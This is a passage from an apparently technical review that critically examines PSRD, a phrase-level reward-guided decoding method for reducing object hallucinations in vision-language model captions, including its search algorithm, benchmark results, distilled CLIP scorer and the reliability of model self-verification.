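That may be right, but CHAIR marks only the names of objects, so a position can have a high rate either because the names there are often wrong or because many names occur there. For example, the only object name in "A cat sits beside it" is the second word, so no later word could count as an error. Dividing the errors at each position by the number of object names there would separate the two explanations. The practical conclusion is the same either way, since a program can prevent a wrong "cat" only by acting before the model writes it.

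Signs of a hallucination also appear before the object is named. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention patterns of vision-language models in the words leading up to correct and hallucinated objects. Attention was more diffuse before hallucinated objects, and the difference grew as the name approached. This suggests that the model drifts gradually towards the error, and the drift need not begin exactly at a phrase boundary.

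Errors also vary with a sentence's position in the caption. Saito and colleagues found them most often in the second to fourth sentences. The first sentence and those after the sixth were more reliable, perhaps because they tend to be general summaries. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, deal with unreliable later sentences by cutting the caption short. They always keep the first sentence, then compare how probable each later sentence is given the image and given a blank input. They end the caption before the first sentence that the image does not make sufficiently more probable. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, this reduced the response-level hallucination rate from 21.9% to 10.9%. However, shortening a caption cannot increase its coverage of the image. PSRD instead replaces the bad phrase, which gives the model another chance to describe something that is there.

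### Searching for a better phrase

PSRD can change a phrase in two ways. It can force a different first token, identified by its rank k in the base model's probabilities, with k = 0 for the most probable. It can also have the model write the phrase with visual contrastive decoding (VCD) at strength α. R(k, α) is the reward model's score for the resulting phrase, and the search looks for a combination with

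R(k, α) > τ

The threshold τ is 30 by default. The program accepts any phrase that scores above it, without searching for the best possible one.

The search begins without contrastive decoding, at α = 0. The program forces each of the K most probable first tokens in turn, where K is 5 by default, lets the base model finish each phrase and scores the results. Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a sofa with a cushion and a lamp, and the text so far is "A dog lies on a sofa". With invented scores, the five candidates might be:

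| Rank k | Phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | with a cat beside it | 24 |
| 1 | and a lamp stands behind it | 31 |
| 2 | next to a cushion | 33 |
| 3 | while a person sits nearby | 22 |
| 4 | looking at the camera | 27 |

On its own, the base model would have chosen "with" as the first word and added a cat. "With" could equally have introduced the lamp, so its low score comes from the phrase it led to. PSRD changes tokens, both by forcing the first word and through contrastive decoding, but it can only score the result after the model has finished the phrase. The score also doesn't show which word is wrong, so each attempt means writing a whole phrase again.

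If none of the five phrases passes, PSRD turns to contrastive decoding. It keeps one of the first tokens, rewrites the phrase at a small strength δ, which is 0.5 by default, and measures how much the score has risen:

m = [R(k, δ) − R(k, 0)] / δ

It then estimates how much further α has to go:

next α = δ + η · [τ − R(k, δ)] / m

This is a step of the secant method, which draws a straight line through two known points and follows it to the target. The relaxation factor η = 1.1 makes the step 10% longer because the score usually rises less steeply as α grows.

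To take an invented example, suppose a phrase scores 26 at α = 0 and 27.5 at α = 0.5:

m = (27.5 − 26) / 0.5 = 3

next α = 0.5 + 1.1 × (30 − 27.5) / 3 ≈ 1.42

If the score changed with α in a straight line, it would be about 30.25 at α = 1.42, just above the threshold. The real score may be quite different because it moves in jumps. Under greedy decoding, the phrase stays the same until α is large enough to change a word, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Zhang and colleagues found that the score rose with α in 115 of 145 groups of sentences, or 79%. In the other 30, the straight line is not a useful guide, and the program has to try something else.

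### Two versions of the search

Zhang and colleagues describe the search in their main text and again as pseudocode in an appendix. The two versions differ in several ways:

| | Main text | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| End of the search at α = 0 | After all K first tokens | At the first one that passes |
| Phrase accepted at α = 0 | The highest-scoring one | The first to pass, in order of probability |
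| First tokens tried with contrastive decoding | Only the best | All K, starting with the best |
| Limit on α | Applied before each attempt | One attempt can exceed it |
| If nothing passes | Best phrase found so far | Best phrase from α = 0 |

In the example above, the main text's version generates all five phrases and selects the cushion, while the pseudocode stops after two and selects the lamp. The pseudocode needs much less computation for captions that are mostly correct, because it generates no alternatives when the first attempt is good. It also stays closer to what the base model would have written. The main text's version always generates five phrases, but it uses the reward model's ranking as well as its threshold.

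Both versions add a phrase to the caption even if every attempt has failed, so a hallucination can stay in the caption when none of the model's five starts leads to a better continuation. The threshold may also cause pointless searches. A phrase such as "creating a cosy atmosphere" makes no claim about a particular object and would probably get a low CLIP score for any photograph, however often the model rewrote it.

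The pseudocode also seems to contain a small mistake. After the first secant step, it divides the latest change in the score by α instead of by the latest change in α. This makes the slope too low, so the program applies more contrast than the correct formula would. If the phrase in the example scored 29.4 at α = 1.42, a correct secant step would give α ≈ 1.74, but the pseudocode gives 1.91. The default cap of 3 on α limits the error.

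### Results for captions

Zhang and colleagues compare PSRD on AMBER with results for other methods that they took from earlier publications, so the comparison is less direct than it appears. Several of these figures also stand in the results of Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Octopus*, a method that chooses between three kinds of contrastive decoding, or none, at every token. Suo and colleagues list different scores for the unguided model:

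| AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR | Coverage | Response-level rate | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, Suo and colleagues | 8.0% | 44.5% | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| VCD | 6.7% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 2.0% |
| M3ID | 6.0% | 48.9% | 26.0% | 1.5% |
| Octopus | 4.8% | 49.2% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| Unguided, Zhang and colleagues | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| PSRD | 3.9% | 48.2% | 20.1% | 2.0% |

When each method is compared with the unguided model in its own publication, PSRD still reduces hallucinations the most. It cuts CHAIR by 50% and the response-level rate by 45%, compared with 40% and 25% for Octopus. However, PSRD lowers coverage by 2.8 points, while VCD, M3ID and Octopus all raise it in the results of Suo and colleagues. VCD appears to lose coverage, from 51.0% to 46.5%, only when its score is compared with that of an unguided model from a different set of experiments. M3ID and Octopus both have lower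 Cog scores than PSRD, although Zhang and colleagues write that PSRD beats the other methods on this measure.

The results for other base models are similar, with one exception:

| AMBER, base model | CHAIR without and with PSRD | Coverage without and with PSRD | Response-level rate without and with PSRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.4% → 4.4% | 46.4% → 47.8% | 31.1% → 20.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.7% → 4.7% | 49.4% → 52.0% | 28.8% → 24.1% |
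| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.1% → 4.7% | 55.8% → 45.3% | 37.6% → 21.1% |

With PSRD, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's captions mention almost a fifth fewer of the objects in the image, a loss of coverage that Zhang and colleagues call slight. Some of the improvement in CHAIR may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects. Coverage may fall because LLaVA-NeXT-7B names things that the reward model, trained on phrases from an older, weaker model, does not recognize.

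PSRD also reduces errors on prompts designed to provoke confident hallucinations. It lowered CHAIR for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 9.0% to 5.0% and the response-level hallucination rate from 42.5% to 22.0%. Coverage fell from 51.6% to 48.9%, about as much as with ordinary requests.

On Object HalBench, 10.1% of PSRD's responses contain a hallucinated object, and 4.1% of the objects it mentions are wrong. Both rates are low, but the size of the improvement is hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues use the doubtful baseline of 46.3% and 22.6%, whereas Suo and colleagues list 25.0% and 9.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. PSRD reduces the share of responses with a hallucinated object by 78% relative to the first baseline and by 60% relative to the second.

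Caption length probably explains much of this disagreement. *ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the model's normal output with a version that relies more heavily on text, computed with one extra attention layer. In its COCO test, the unguided model had a response-level rate of 26.2% with captions of up to 64 tokens and 55.0% with captions of up to 128. The method's own rates were 20.0% and 49.8%. In their Object HalBench comparison for PSRD, Zhang and colleagues list the short-caption figure of 20.0% alongside figures of nearly 50% for methods such as M3ID. They give no length limit for PSRD's captions, so it is unclear which of these results to compare it with.

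On MMHal-Bench, PSRD raises the overall score from 1.55 to 2.92 out of 6 and lowers the share of answers with hallucinations from 76% to 49%. Octopus scores 2.61 and 50%. Since the benchmark has only 96 questions, the difference between 49% and 50% is a single answer. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) counts eight categories of questions. With about a dozen questions per category, there are too few to tell reliably which kinds of error PSRD prevents. But the improvement over the unguided model is large enough to suggest that PSRD helps with more than naming objects in captions.

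### Yes/no questions

A one-word answer gives PSRD little text to steer, so for yes/no questions the model first writes a caption. The caption begins "The image features", and PSRD steers it as usual. PSRD then places the caption before the question, and the model answers with both the text and the image available.

| Benchmark | Metric | Unguided model | Octopus | PSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER yes/no questions | Accuracy | 67.0% | 76.7% | 81.2% |
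| AMBER yes/no questions | F1 | 71.1% | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| POPE | Accuracy | 82.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| POPE | F1 | 80.4% | 83.4% | 86.0% |

The gains on AMBER are substantial, but some of them may come from having a caption at all. Suo and colleagues asked the POPE questions directly, adding only an instruction to answer in one word. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test in which the unguided model first writes its own caption and then answers. Even a caption with errors could help, because the model would already have listed the main objects. If the list doesn't include a chair, the model might also be more likely to say that there is no chair. That would improve accuracy on absent objects, where LLaVA-1.5 does poorly, but could produce wrong answers about objects that are in the image but missing from the caption.

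The POPE scores are also close to those of much simpler methods. Wan and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 85.0% and an F1 of 85.5% on the COCO questions without having the model write a caption first. PSRD scores 1.1 points higher in accuracy and 0.5 points higher in F1.

### Which parts of the search matter

Zhang and colleagues changed or removed parts of the search and tested each version with LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. They did not report response-level rates for different values of K:

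| Version | CHAIR | Coverage | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| PSRD with K = 1 | 8.3% | 52.0% | |
| PSRD with K = 3 | 6.7% | 47.1% | |
| PSRD with K = 5 (default) | 3.9% | 48.2% | 20.1% |
| No contrastive decoding | 3.5% | 41.7% | 14.7% |
| Delayed intervention | 6.1% | 47.5% | 33.6% |

Most of the reduction in hallucinations comes from the choice of first token. With K = 1, the program must keep the most probable first token and can only adjust the strength of contrastive decoding. CHAIR is then between 8.3% and 8.5%, depending on the limit on α, which is slightly worse than without guidance. It falls to 6.7% with K = 3 and 3.9% with K = 5. The improvement had not levelled off at K = 5, so a larger K might reduce hallucinations further, though it would require more computation.

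Without contrastive decoding, PSRD hallucinates even less, but coverage drops from 48.2% to 41.7%. In the pseudocode, removing it directly affects only phrases for which none of the five starts passed. PSRD without contrast would keep the best of the five, while the full version is meant to produce a phrase that matches the image more closely. The results suggest that these rewritten phrases mention more of the objects in the image, along with a few that are not there. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors could leave contrastive decoding out and save time as well.

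Other details of the search make little difference. Changing the first contrastive strength δ from 0.5 to 0.2 or 1.0 moves CHAIR by at most 0.2 points. Raising the limit on α from 3 to 4 leaves CHAIR at 3.9% but lowers coverage from 48.2% to 45.9%. The exact phrase boundaries do not seem to be critical either, since detecting new phrases by changes in the model's uncertainty instead of punctuation gives a CHAIR of 4.1% and a coverage of 46.6%.

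Timing matters more. In the delayed version, PSRD starts its changes at a random point in the first half of the phrase and keeps the words before it. CHAIR rises from 3.9% to 6.1%, and the response-level rate is 33.6%, not far below the unguided model's. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the start of a phrase is especially vulnerable. The result does show that PSRD should intervene early, but the delayed version cannot remove a wrong object that the model has already named, so it would be at a disadvantage even if every object name were equally likely to be wrong. A test that went back to the start of the phrase but forced a change at a later word, then rewrote all the words after it, would give better evidence of where the wrong choices arise.

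Hu and colleagues provide separate evidence that contrastive decoding benefits from good timing. They trained a detector, a small classifier that reads the model's attention patterns, to switch it on when a hallucination seems likely. They then compared this with other schedules on 100 COCO images, averaging over five forms of contrastive decoding:

| When contrastive decoding is active | CHAIR | Response-level rate |
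|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% |
| At every token | 13.1% | 36.4% |
| At a random 70% of tokens | 14.6% | 36.9% |
| At about 70% of tokens, chosen by the detector | 12.3% | 32.4% |

Since the last two schedules intervene about equally often, the detector's advantage cannot come from intervening less. However, the sample is small, and the detector is active at 70% of tokens, which extends well beyond the starts of phrases. The experiment is stronger evidence for selective intervention in general than for PSRD's choice of when to intervene.

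The same experiments raise the question of how well PSRD would work on newer models. Hu and colleagues tested VCD on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, both much more recent than any base model Zhang and colleagues tested with PSRD. Applying ordinary VCD at every token raised the response-level hallucination rate for both models on both COCO and AMBER, compared with ordinary sampling. When the detector decided when to apply VCD, the rate fell in three of these four cases. PSRD might also do better than VCD alone, because it uses VCD selectively and chooses first tokens without it.

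### Preventing later errors

An early hallucination can lead to others, so correcting it should make the rest of the caption more reliable. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues average the change in CHAIR from each phrase to the next:

accumulation rate = [(CHAIR₂ − CHAIR₁) + … + (CHAIR_N − CHAIR_{N−1})] / (N − 1)

Here CHAIR₁ is the score for the first phrase and N is the number of phrases. The rate is 0.35% for the unguided model, 0.40% for M3ID and 0.07% for PSRD. Zhang and colleagues describe PSRD's rate as about seven times lower than the unguided model's, but it is five times lower.

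All the intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving

accumulation rate = (CHAIR_N − CHAIR₁) / (N − 1)

The measure thus depends only on the first and last phrases. In a caption of ten phrases, CHAIR would rise by about 3.2 points from first to last without guidance and by 0.6 points with PSRD. This shows that PSRD keeps later phrases nearly as accurate as early ones, but that could be just because it checks each of them. One could test whether early corrections prevent later errors by applying PSRD to only the first few phrases and seeing whether the remaining, unguided phrases improved.

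### Time and fluency

PSRD takes 4.0 times as long as M3ID at the default threshold. M3ID is slow because it runs the base model twice for every token. Wan and colleagues measured M3ID at 2.03 times the duration of ordinary decoding for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, compared with 2.01 for VCD and 1.07 for their own method. If these ratios carry over, PSRD takes about eight times as long as the unguided model. A caption that took the unguided model 3.5 seconds on the graphics card used by Wan and colleagues would take PSRD about 28 seconds.

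Most of this time must go into writing phrases that PSRD then discards. Writing an eight-token phrase once takes eight passes through the base model, so writing five versions takes 40. Each version written with contrastive decoding takes 16, because every token needs two passes. If all five initial versions fail and PSRD makes two contrastive attempts for each, the total is 40 + 5 × 2 × 16 = 200 passes instead of eight. Using CLIP as the scorer avoids a further query to the large model for every version, but PSRD still needs these 200 passes to write them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the same search would take with LLaVA-1.5-7B judging the phrases itself, so the time saved by distillation is unknown.

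PSRD takes extra time, but Zhang and colleagues report that its CHAIR score is 67.2% lower than M3ID's. They attribute this result to AMBER, but the figure matches their Object HalBench scores of 12.5% for M3ID and 4.1% for PSRD. On AMBER, the score falls from 6.0% to 3.9%, a 35% reduction. M3ID's Object HalBench score is also uncertain, because Suo and colleagues list it as 7.3%, which would make the reduction 44%.

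Users can trade accuracy for speed by lowering τ. As Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 30 to 20, more phrases passed without a search, so decoding became faster and CHAIR rose. Changing τ requires no retraining, although a reward model with a different range of scores would need a different value.

Forcing improbable first tokens and subtracting logits, as contrastive decoding does, could both make the text awkward. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity at different values of α, which sets the strength of contrastive decoding. Perplexity changed little overall and rose slightly at some of the higher values. This check does not isolate the effect of forcing first tokens, the part of PSRD that reduces hallucinations the most.

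In a second test, GPT-4o-mini compared finished captions by PSRD and M3ID for 500 AMBER images, judging fluency, grammar and readability. It preferred PSRD in 48.5% of cases and M3ID in 37.5%, and rated the rest as equally good. PSRD's captions therefore seem at least as fluent as M3ID's. But M3ID also alters the model's probabilities at every token, which may reduce fluency. The comparison did not include the unguided model, so how much PSRD reduces fluency, if at all, remains unmeasured.

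## How much of the large model's accuracy the small one keeps

Distillation can lose accuracy because the teacher, LLaVA-1.5-7B, mislabels some phrases and because the CLIP student reproduces the teacher's labels imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues tested the teacher on 3,407 samples, using AMBER's caption-checking tool as the reference. They tested the student on two sets of sentences, AMBER HalDet and M-HalDetect. AMBER HalDet contains sentences from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of AMBER images, labeled by the same tool. Human annotators labeled M-HalDetect.

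They also tested two scorers that never saw the teacher's judgements: Open-CLIP, from which the student starts, and FG-CLIP, a version built to match finer details. The published results are:

| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3,407 samples | 87.4% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Student | AMBER HalDet | 80.5% | 88.9% | 88.6% |
| Open-CLIP | AMBER HalDet | 75.0% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
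| FG-CLIP | AMBER HalDet | 53.1% | 48.8% | 93.6% |
| Student | M-HalDetect | 72.0% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Open-CLIP | M-HalDetect | 68.9% | 80.4% | 77.1% |
| FG-CLIP | M-HalDetect | 60.6% | 53.6% | 85.9% |

The teacher's accuracy was 87.4% and the student's was 80.5%, but their tests had very different mixes of classes. Accuracy depends on that mix, so the gap of about seven points is not a reliable measure of the accuracy lost in distillation.

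### Working out the mix

Zhang and colleagues do not give the class shares, but the three published figures determine them. Let π be the share of items in the positive class, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. The model correctly calls a share πR of all items positive. Since only a fraction P of its positive calls are right, it makes πR/P positive calls in total. Its errors are the positives it misses and the negatives it calls positive:

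1 − A = π(1 − R) + π(R/P − R)

π = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

For the teacher, this gives 0.126 / 0.204, or 62%. For the three models tested on AMBER HalDet, it gives 87%, 78% and 45%, which can't be right, because all three classified the same sentences. The likeliest explanation is that the table has its precision and recall headings the wrong way round:

| Implied share of positives | AMBER HalDet, as printed | AMBER HalDet, swapped | M-HalDetect, as printed | M-HalDetect, swapped |
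|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 87% | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Open-CLIP | 78% | 86% | 75% | 72% |
| FG-CLIP | 45% | 86% | 45% | 71% |

The headings are very likely swapped, because switching them makes the models' results match on both test sets to within rounding error.

The paper is also unclear about which class is positive. Its training loss treats grounded phrases as positive, but its analysis of the scores treats hallucinated ones as positive. In the student's tests, positive must mean grounded, because 86% of the sentences are positive and they can hardly all be hallucinated when only 36.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions on AMBER contain a hallucinated object. The M-HalDetect results are consistent with this. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) reports that about 30% of the text written by InstructBLIP, the model that produced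 the M-HalDetect descriptions, is hallucinated. There is no similar evidence to show which class the teacher's 62% refers to.

One can calculate how often each model correctly classifies examples from each of the two classes. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

| Model | Test set | Grounded sentences recognised | Hallucinated sentences recognised | Balanced accuracy |
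|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | AMBER HalDet | 89% | 27–30% | 58–59% |
| Open-CLIP | AMBER HalDet | 81% | 40% | 60% |
| FG-CLIP | AMBER HalDet | 49% | 80% | 64% |
| Student | M-HalDetect | 88% | 32% | 60% |
| Open-CLIP | M-HalDetect | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| FG-CLIP | M-HalDetect | 54% | 78% | 66% |

The teacher correctly classifies 89% of one class and 84% of the other, for a balanced accuracy of 87%. The student misses about seven in ten hallucinated sentences. A program that labelled every sentence grounded would score 86% on AMBER HalDet, compared with the student's 80.5%, and would nearly match the student on M-HalDetect. The student is more accurate than Open-CLIP because it labels more sentences as grounded, and most sentences in these test sets are.

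The same arithmetic changes how the ablations on M-HalDetect should be interpreted. The fall from 87.8% to 73.9% without the discriminative loss is probably a fall in recall, not precision. If so, all five versions of the student have a balanced accuracy between 60% and 63%, with the complete version at the bottom of that range. The M-HalDetect results are therefore no evidence that the extra losses or the confidence weights help the student tell the classes apart.

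### Why the student may be better than this

A strict or lenient cut-off can hide how well a scorer separates two groups, and Zhang and colleagues do not state the cut-off they used for classification. They report an overlap of 0.348 between the student's score distributions for grounded and hallucinated items on AMBER HalDet. If that is the area shared by the two distributions, the best cut-off has a balanced accuracy of 1 − 0.348/2, or about 83%, close to the teacher's 87%.

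That is hard to reconcile with the classification results, though. If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that accepts 89% of the grounded items would catch about 74% of the hallucinated ones, not 27–30%. Perhaps the overlap comes from short phrases and the classification results from whole sentences, or perhaps the distributions have unusual shapes. The student could keep anywhere from about a quarter of the teacher's advantage over guessing at the cut-off used ((59 − 50) / (87 − 50)) to about nine tenths at the best one ((83 − 50) / (87 − 50)). Even this range assumes that the two test sets are equally difficult.

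PSRD's caption results suggest that the figure is well above the bottom of the range. When the search stops at the first phrase to pass, a student that accepted 70% of hallucinated phrases could directly prevent at most 30% of them, yet PSRD halves CHAIR on AMBER. Preventing one error may prevent some later ones, but the student probably also does better in use than in the classification tests. AMBER HalDet keeps only sentences with at least two objects, whereas PSRD scores phrases, and a threshold of 30 may be stricter than the cut-off in those tests. The search also benefits whenever the student ranks a true phrase above a false one for the same image, even if its scores aren't comparable between images.

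Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP, a model about as large as PSRD's teacher, on M-HalDetect's human labels, and it classified 79.2% of sentences correctly. Much higher accuracy is unlikely, because two of the researchers agreed on 83% of the words when they independently labelled the same ten images.

### What counts as correct

The teacher's 87.4% measures how far the teacher agrees with AMBER's tool about objects, not how reliable its other judgements are. The tool, as Wang and colleagues describe it, extracts the nouns from a text, keeps those on a list of annotated objects and checks only whether each object is in the image. If a caption mentions "a red sofa" and the sofa is grey, the tool finds no error. PSRD's teacher also has to check attributes, quantities and positions, so when it rightly rejects the red sofa, the test counts this as a mistake.

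The sample may also have been easy. About 14% of the sentences in AMBER HalDet are hallucinated, but at least 38% of the teacher's samples are, whichever class is treated as positive. Ordinary captions probably wouldn't contain so many errors. If the sample includes errors from noisy images or speculative requests, which are easier to reject, the result overstates how well the teacher judges ordinary captions.

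Other tests of LLaVA-1.5 gave much lower figures. The model rejected 71.5% of the absent objects that AMBER's annotators had chosen, but in the test by Chen and colleagues it rejected fewer than 40% of the absent objects it had named itself. Part of the gap may arise because the model repeats its own misperceptions when asked about them, but the tests also used different images and wording.

### Judging one's own errors

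In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six vision-language models answered questions about medical images from five datasets and then judged whether answers were correct. They accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Next, every model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own. For example, a judge that accepts 60% of another model's errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

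When the models were asked the question again without seeing the proposed answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. This suggests that they misread the image and were not merely swayed by a plausible answer. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general benchmarks than on medical images. But a model's preference for its own errors is a direct problem for PSRD, because its teacher labels only phrases it wrote itself.

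In MirageCheck, a more demanding check, the model first answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer. It then identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the two answers, examines the image for that detail alone, and decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 points compared with the best alternative that also hid the proposed answer. The procedure would be far too slow during decoding, but a teacher labels each training phrase only once, so PSRD could use several queries per phrase during labeling without slowing the finished system.

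Chen and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B's judgements of its own caption sentences to choose examples for retraining it. After one round, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 49.0% to 46.7%, or to 45.6% with a search that looked ahead to the end of the caption. With the same search, checking complete captions against human object labels instead gave 44.0%, and using both the judgements and the labels gave 32.0%. The model's own judgements clearly contained useful information, but most of the gain appeared only when human labels were used too. The main comparison is not entirely consistent with this, since a "self-rewarding" baseline with a simpler search reached 38.4%.

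In geometry, a model can lose accuracy by selecting among its own answers. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had six models write four answers to each of 754 problems and then pick the best. Taking the most common answer worked better for four of them. One model, VLAA-Thinker-3B, solved 44.2% of the problems with greedy decoding but only 27.5% when it picked from its own answers, and 31.6% when it picked without seeing the image. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models make poor use of the image when checking answers. However, only two of the six chose better without the image, and solving geometry problems is very different from checking whether an object appears in an image.

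Newer models don't necessarily check themselves well either. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) told two models that their previous response might be wrong and had them rewrite it, over four rounds. On AMBER, the response-level hallucination rate of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 54.2% to 64.4%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores did not change. With explanations from HalluScope-8B, a model trained to find and explain hallucinations, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell from 33.3% to 20.5%, and its coverage stayed at about 51%. PSRD reached a similar rate, 20.1%, but lost coverage. LLaVA-1.5-7B could evidently write better captions once another model located the errors. The same feedback barely helped Qwen3-VL-8B, whose rate fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%.

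### Counts, attributes and relations

Label errors and CLIP's limits may compound each other for details other than whether an object is present. In AMBER's yes/no tests, LLaVA-1.5 missed about half of the false claims about attributes and four in ten of those about contact between objects. It also rejected some true claims, and its rejections were correct 88.0% of the time for attributes but only 72.0% for contact. If its judgements of phrases are similar, about half of all wrong colours and counts are labelled as grounded in the training data, and more than a quarter of the phrases it rejects because of a relation are true.

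Phrases in captions may be even harder, because they tend to mix true and false details. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *FINER* that vision-language models make mistakes when a small mismatch appears next to things that are in the image, such as "a small brown dog on a grey sofa" when only the sofa's colour is wrong.

Current models also have more trouble with attributes and relationships than with objects. Jin, Huang and colleagues measured how many of the labelled errors in 3,079 caption samples each model could locate:

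| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.1% | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5% | 68.4% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 73.2% | 64.2% |
| HalluScope-8B | 92.1% | 86.8% | 87.7% |

These figures don't count false alarms, so a model could score well by flagging too much. The last row is still encouraging for distillation. HalluScope-8B is Qwen3-VL-8B trained on nearly 30,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3 Pro, and it found more errors than Gemini 3 Pro did. One reason may be that Gemini inserted many of the errors into correct responses itself, so it could label them without having to detect them. A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's labels are more accurate than the teacher's unaided judgement. PSRD's labels lack this advantage because they are only the teacher's judgements.

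HalluScope-8B is also far larger than CLIP, and as a vision-language model it can relate each word of a phrase to particular parts of the image. The CLIP student compares only a single vector for the whole image with one for the whole phrase. For the student to distinguish "two dogs on a sofa" from "a dog on two sofas", both vectors must encode which number belongs to which noun, in a form that affects their cosine similarity. Training can strengthen this information if the encoders capture it, but CLIP's original task did little to encourage that.

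The student may therefore have learned mainly which objects belong in an image, even though its teacher's prompt covers much more. The published tests cannot confirm or rule this out, because AMBER HalDet includes only object errors, and Zhang and colleagues report a single overall result for M-HalDetect, whose annotators also marked wrong descriptions and relationships. FG-CLIP has higher balanced accuracy on both test sets, which makes it an obvious candidate for the student's starting point.

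### One teacher for several models

PSRD also uses LLaVA-1.5-7B's student to guide InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, neither of which proved a useful teacher. Zhang and colleagues see this as good generalization, which is plausible. The student's only inputs are an image and a piece of text, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the text as long as the errors are similar in kind. Guidance cut CHAIR on AMBER by 48% for InstructBLIP-7B, compared with 50% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Jin, Zhao and colleagues measured models' preference for their own errors, which could even make another model's student the better choice.

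But PSRD helped the stronger LLaVA-1.5-13B less than the 7B version. It cut the 13B model's CHAIR score by 30% and its response-level hallucination rate by 16%, compared with 50% and 45% for the 7B model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's response-level rate fell by 44%, though part of that may reflect its large loss of coverage. A small reward model trained by a weak teacher probably helps less as the base model improves. In visual question answering, *When to Rethink* (2026) found that outside judges made Qwen2.5-VL models' answers more reliable, and that stronger judges helped more.

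The failures also suggest that choosing a teacher is a substantial part of the method. InstructBLIP's failure is puzzling because Wang and colleagues found it better than LLaVA-1.5 at rejecting false claims in AMBER's yes/no questions (80.2% against 71.5% for objects and 76.7% against 51.0% for attributes). Its overall accuracy was also higher, at 76.5% against 72.0%. So a model that can answer simple questions about an image is not necessarily a good teacher. InstructBLIP may have had trouble with PSRD's long checking prompt, or with recognizing its own errors in particular. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for its self-evaluation or for the LLaVA-NeXT student, so both explanations remain possible.

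PSRD needs no human labels for training, but there is no known way to tell in advance whether a teacher is good enough without testing it on data with reliable labels. The evidence best supports the modest claim that a student can guide other models of similar strength if its teacher was good enough.

### A fair test of the student

The teacher and student would have to judge the same phrases, taken from ordinary captions of clean images. Human annotators would label each claim in a phrase as correct or wrong and record the type of error. M-HalDetect already has human labels for parts of sentences, and *OmniHallu* (2026) provides 10,000 samples with labels for individual claims, though only some of the samples are image descriptions. Like Jin, Zhao and colleagues, the testers should fix the set of phrases before any model judges them. They should also include phrases from several base models,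 to separate a model's preference for its own errors from general leniency.

To measure a detection rate of about 70% to within three percentage points, the test needs roughly 900 hallucinated phrases. If 14% of phrases are hallucinated, as in AMBER HalDet, that means labelling about 6,400 phrases. Equally precise results for objects, counts, attributes and relations separately would require more.

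Agreement between student and teacher would show how well distillation worked, but the overall percentage would be misleading, because two models that each called a random 86% of phrases grounded would agree 76% of the time. The testers should report separately how often the student accepts the phrases its teacher accepts and how often it rejects the ones its teacher rejects. Balanced accuracy against the human labels would show how many of the teacher's mistakes the student had copied and how many it had added. They should choose the cut-off on a separate set of phrases, because choosing it on the test items would overstate the student's accuracy.

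Calibration matters for both the teacher and the student. PSRD weights its training examples by the teacher's confidence, so phrases the teacher accepts with 90% confidence should be correct about 90% of the time. The student outputs a cosine score rather than a probability, but a score of 30 should still mean roughly the same thing for a street scene as for a kitchen, and for a colour as for an object. If correct statements about colour usually score 26, a threshold of 30 for all statements will reject most of them, even if the student ranks them well.

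The most direct measurement would be to run PSRD's search twice on a few hundred images, once with the student scoring every phrase and once with LLaVA-1.5-7B scoring them. The second run would be slow, but it would only be needed once. Comparing CHAIR, coverage and time between the two runs would show how much quality distillation loses and how much time it saves.

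## Reward models trained on preference data: M-HalDetect and MRGD

PSRD gets its labels from LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, which costs little but leaves many errors unmarked. Reward models can also learn from outside sources, such as captions in which people have marked the wrong passages, or preference data. Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same image and request, with the better response in each pair labelled. MRGD (multimodal reward-guided decoding) trains a reward model on about 31,000 such pairs, and the model then helps select a caption's sentences one at a time.

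### Human labels and finished captions

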